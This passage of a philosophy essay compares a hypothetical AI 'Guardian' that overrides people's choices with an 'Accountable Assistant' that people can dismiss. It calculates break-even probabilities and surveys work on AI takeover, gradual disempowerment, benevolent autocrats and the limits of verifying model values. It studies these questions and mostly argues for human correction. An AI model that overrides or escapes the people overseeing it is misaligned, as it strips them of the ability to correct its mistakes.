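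Now suppose that nobody minds being dominated. The ten people know all about the Restrained Ruler and prefer a welfare of 8.1 under it to 8 under the Assistant. A republican might say that they have got used to having a master and would feel differently if they had lived without one. That may be true of some of them. But if it is true of none, anyone who still ranks the Assistant higher has to violate the Pareto principle in both its welfare and preference forms, and can't name a person whose complaint the ranking addresses.

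## What changes when benevolence cannot be verified

All these rankings took it for granted that the Guardian knows what is good for people and aims at it. Nobody choosing a real ruler could be sure of either, and doubt can lead even someone who cares only about welfare to prefer a ruler with less power. Suppose the Guardian gives each person 10 if its idea of welfare is right and −50 if it is wrong, since nobody can stop it. The Accountable Assistant gives each person 8 in both cases, because people notice its mistakes and correct them. If *p* is the probability that the Guardian is right, its expected welfare is higher than the Assistant's only when

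10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) > 8

So *p* has to be above 58/60, or about 97 per cent. A Guardian that was 90 per cent likely to be right would have an expected welfare of only 4, half the Assistant's.

### What the break-even probability depends on

People are 2 points better off with the Guardian than with the Assistant if the Guardian is right, and 58 points worse off if it is wrong. Choosing the Guardian therefore makes sense only if the odds that it is right are better than 29 to 1. The table changes one figure at a time.

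| Case | Guardian right | Guardian wrong | Assistant | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10 | −50 | 8 | 96.7% |
| Milder failure | 10 | 0 | 8 | 80% |
| Worse failure | 10 | −500 | 8 | 99.6% |
| Greater benefit | 20 | −50 | 8 | 82.9% |
| Less helpful Assistant | 10 | −50 | 2 | 86.7% |

People whose lives are already good have little to gain from the Guardian and much to lose, but those in a desperate position should accept much worse odds. For example, someone with a painful illness that only the Guardian could cure, whose welfare under the Assistant would be −40, should choose the Guardian if it has more than a one in six chance of being right.

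The Assistant's 8 depends on people catching its mistakes, because the power to dismiss an agent does little for their welfare if they can't tell when to use it. Let *q* be the chance that they catch a mistake, and suppose a mistake they miss leaves them with −50, as it would under the Guardian. If both agents start from the same idea of welfare, the Guardian is the better choice only if the odds that it is right are better than 29*q* to 1. That means a probability above 93.5 per cent if people catch half the mistakes and above 74 per cent if they catch one in ten. If they never catch any, the Guardian is the better choice as long as it has some chance of being right.

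A welfarist can also consider agents with intermediate powers, such as a Guardian that can delay the cook's transfer for a year but can't cancel it. This limited Guardian can do less good and less harm than the full Guardian, so suppose it gives people 8.5 if it is right and 6 if it is wrong. It beats the Assistant when *p* is above 80 per cent, and the full Guardian beats it only when *p* is above 97.4 per cent. Between those two figures, the agent with a small power to override people ranks highest on expected welfare alone, above the agent with a large power and the agent with none.

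### How the Guardian could be wrong

The Guardian could be wrong about the facts. Perhaps the cook's restaurant would have done well. The Guardian could check its forecasts by letting some doubtful transfers through, but if it cancels all of them, nobody sees how those restaurants would have done, and its record looks perfect. Mistakes of this kind are usually limited, though. They affect one person at a time, and losing a good restaurant is bad but probably not as bad as −50. If a mistake left the cook with 5, the Guardian would need to be right only 60 per cent of the time.

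A wrong theory of welfare is more dangerous, because it affects everyone at once and better forecasting doesn't reveal it. A Guardian that believed only pleasure mattered might keep people contented and idle, and it would be succeeding by its own measurements. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, take up this problem in *Positive Alignment* (2026). They want AI systems to promote human flourishing as well as avoid harm, and they ask who has the standing to define flourishing. They suggest individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or some combination, but don't choose among them.

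They are surer that a system should not treat the human good as settled. Individuals often misjudge what will make them better off, and cultures revise their values, so they argue that such a system would soon become oppressive. They also claim that any centralised attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism", because the relevant knowledge is local and spread across many people. They do not object to a user authorising a system to hold her to her own long-term goals, but they reject a system that sets those goals for her, as the Guardian does for the cook.

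"Inevitably" seems too strong for a superintelligence, which might be able to collect all that local knowledge. The same reply applies to Mill's claim about how well people know their own circumstances. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend that many communities adapt AI systems to their own values and that people be able to leave one community for another. A better reason for this arrangement is that if ten communities rely on ten different ideas of welfare, a mistaken idea harms only one of them. Its members can see that their neighbours are doing better and can move before things get as bad as −50.

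This works only for people who are free to leave. In one of their examples, a parent buys a set of values for a homeschooling assistant, and the child who has to learn from it gets no say. Consulting the public doesn't necessarily give people control either. They also report that OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people about how its models should behave and changed some of its rules as a result, but the company made the final decision and rejected some proposals as too risky.

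Developers' reports suggest that nobody can yet verify a model's values to anything like a 97 per cent standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model is right about what is good for people. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short.

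### When rulers stop needing people

Even a Guardian with the right values might not keep them. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of losing them in any year, it has about a 97 per cent chance of keeping them for thirty years and about a 90 per cent chance for a century. Someone deciding whether to install it permanently has to consider the longer period.

The way a society treats its members can also change even if no AI system's values do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers to defend it. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems did the work, paid for the state through taxes on their profits and ran the security forces, a government would have much less reason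 to care what its citizens wanted, and citizens couldn't threaten it with a strike or revolt.

Their main comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they depend less on them. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy, so a government that could manage without taxes may still serve its citizens. But Norway was already democratic when it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to run the country, whereas a state run by AI would need its citizens for neither money nor labour.

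Kulveit and colleagues think the change could look benevolent at first, with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Anyone who judged the new system by people's welfare in those years would rate it highly, even though the pressures that had kept governments attentive to people were disappearing. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition between countries to make the change hard to resist, and the loss of human influence to be effectively irreversible. They think that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent the change, because the designers and their employers would face the same competition.

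The Accountable Assistant is also vulnerable to this. Its ten people can dismiss it, but suppose that after thirty years it grows their food, treats their illnesses and runs their power supply, and nobody else remembers how. They would still have the right to dismiss it, but doing so might kill them. To remain able to correct the Assistant's errors, they would have to keep doing some work it could do better, and accept somewhat less than 8.

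How badly people fare under a ruler that doesn't care about them depends on what the ruler does want. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes that AI systems gain great power and have no concern for human flourishing, then asks whether humans would lose power as a result. They wouldn't necessarily, because one party can gain power without others losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and influence, while other people gain longer lives.

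He considers three ways people could lose out. AI systems might dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them. They might incapacitate people by taking away what they need to build a good life, such as food, shelter and company. Or they might disenfranchise humanity, leaving people with no influence on where civilisation goes. Disenfranchised people could still live comfortably, for instance if humans kept the Earth while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy.

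Bales thinks large-scale incapacitation is most likely if AI systems have goals for which more resources are always better. A system with modest goals would have little reason to take everything people have. A system would also have little reason to force people to work unless it was strong enough to overpower them but still needed their labour, and even then trading with them might take fewer resources. He concludes that the arguments for expecting radical disempowerment are still speculative. So a Guardian that turned out to be indifferent to people might leave them with 5 or with −50, depending on how much it wanted. The break-even probability is 60 per cent in the first case and 97 per cent in the second.

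Domination in Pettit's sense requires far fewer assumptions. Bales says that if AI systems ran the armed forces and the economy, they could plausibly control people whenever they wished, whether or not they ever did. He sets this case aside because it is relatively clear, and takes no position on whether Pettit and Sparrow are right to object to it.

### Learning from a ruler's record

People can switch from the Assistant to the Guardian but not back, which is a reason to wait. Suppose that a tenth of their lives under the Assistant would be long enough to find out for certain whether the Guardian is right. If it is, they switch and end up with 9.8, which is 0.2 points less than if they had installed the Guardian immediately. If it isn't, they stay with the Assistant and have 8, which is 58 points more. Installing the Guardian immediately would therefore be better only if *p* were above 99.7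 per cent.

That calculation assumes they can find out. The record of human autocrats suggests that it is hard to judge how good a ruler was, even afterwards. Admirers of benevolent autocrats usually point to economic growth, above all in Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew, and economists have tested whether autocrats caused such growth.

*Benevolent Autocrats* (Easterly, 2011) starts from the established findings that average growth is not reliably different under autocracy and democracy, but varies more under autocracy. Most very fast growth therefore happens under autocrats. One explanation is that good autocrats do a lot of good and bad ones do a lot of harm. If so, growth should differ greatly between autocrats and be fairly steady during each one's rule. Easterly found that it swings widely during a single autocrat's rule. In data from 1858 to 2004, annual growth within autocrats' terms had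 a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. The estimated differences between autocrats had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, but a simulation in which leaders made no difference still produced 4.0 points, because averages over a few volatile years differ by chance.

In most of his samples, leaders explained less of the variation under autocracy than under democracy, but in one they explained slightly more. Later papers in this literature acknowledge that growth also tends to change when an autocrat dies in office of illness or accident. Autocrats therefore probably do affect growth, but it is hard to tell which of them helped.

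Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate how much national leaders since 1950 had affected economic growth. Of about 650 who had been in power for at least three years, only about 45 had an effect that could be distinguished from zero. Judging leaders by the average growth rate during their terms was less accurate than assuming that all leaders were equally good. People who had prospered for ten years under a ruler would therefore have learned very little about whether the ruler was the reason.

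The harm autocrats do seems easier to detect than the good. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, studied 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 and counted the autocrats whose countries grew significantly faster or slower than average. Chance alone would put 2.5 per cent of autocrats in each group. They found 3.3 per cent in the fast group, which could easily be luck, and 6.8 per cent in the slow group, which is too many to be luck. Growth didn't detectably change when autocrats in the fast group took power, so they mostly seem to have inherited it, but it fell when those in the slow group took power.

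We can't use 3.3 per cent as the probability that an autocrat is benevolent, since many well-meaning rulers may have had effects too small to detect. Growth is also different from welfare, and Easterly and Pennings remark that many rulers famous for economic achievements are almost as famous for tyranny. Rizio and Skali point out that an autocrat can promote growth for selfish reasons, for instance because he owns much of the economy or because his allies would remove him if it failed. Counting every autocrat who presided over fast growth would therefore exaggerate how many were benevolent.

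It is unclear how much of this applies to a superintelligence. Its developers could run thousands of copies in simulated societies before giving it any power, which nobody can do with a politician. But those tests would be informative only if the system behaved the same way in a simulation as it would when governing a real country.

### Whether the risk is the whole objection

Welfarists can explain people's objection to the Restrained Ruler by the risk that it will turn on them. If the probability of this is *r* and it would leave them with −50, their expected welfare is 8 − 58*r*, so any risk puts the Ruler below the Assistant, and a risk of one in 100 puts it 0.58 points below. Welfarists think people apply their sensible fear of real rulers to one for which *r* is zero. On this account, people are right to want the power to dismiss their rulers, and are mistaken only if they still want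 it when they know that they will never need it and that having it would lower their welfare.

Republicans reply that this explains why domination is risky but not what is wrong with it. If *r* falls to one in a million, the welfarist's complaint shrinks to 0.00006 points, but the republican's stays the same, because the slave of a kindly master is still a slave. The welfarist argument treats people's power over their ruler as insurance, which they should give up once the Guardian is more than 97 per cent likely to be right. Republicans think people are entitled to that power even when keeping it lowers their expected welfare.

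Somebody also has to estimate the probability that the Guardian is benevolent. Suppose one of the ten people puts it at 99 per cent and the other nine put it at 90. If she can install the Guardian, she decides for all ten based on her own estimate. A welfarist will ask whether that estimate is accurate, but a republican will object to her having that power over the other nine even if it is.

While the doubt remains, welfarists and republicans both prefer the Assistant to the Guardian, but they may want different safeguards. A panel of foreign inspectors could watch the Guardian and replace it with the Assistant if necessary. If the inspectors were honest and competent, and always acted before a mistake did any harm, people would have 10 when the Guardian was right and 8 when it was wrong. A welfarist should then prefer the inspected Guardian to the Assistant, however uncertain she is. A republican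 would object that the panel is only a second master, because the ten people control neither the inspectors nor the Guardian.

A survey could offer some evidence about which side better describes people's judgements. Researchers could ask people how much welfare they would give up to have the Assistant instead of the Ruler, and vary the chance that the Ruler will turn on them. If people object only to the risk, the amount should fall towards zero as the Ruler becomes more reliable. If they also object to being in the Ruler's power, it should level off above zero. Welfarists could still attribute the remaining amount to perceived risk, because people who are told that a ruler is perfectly safe may not believe it.
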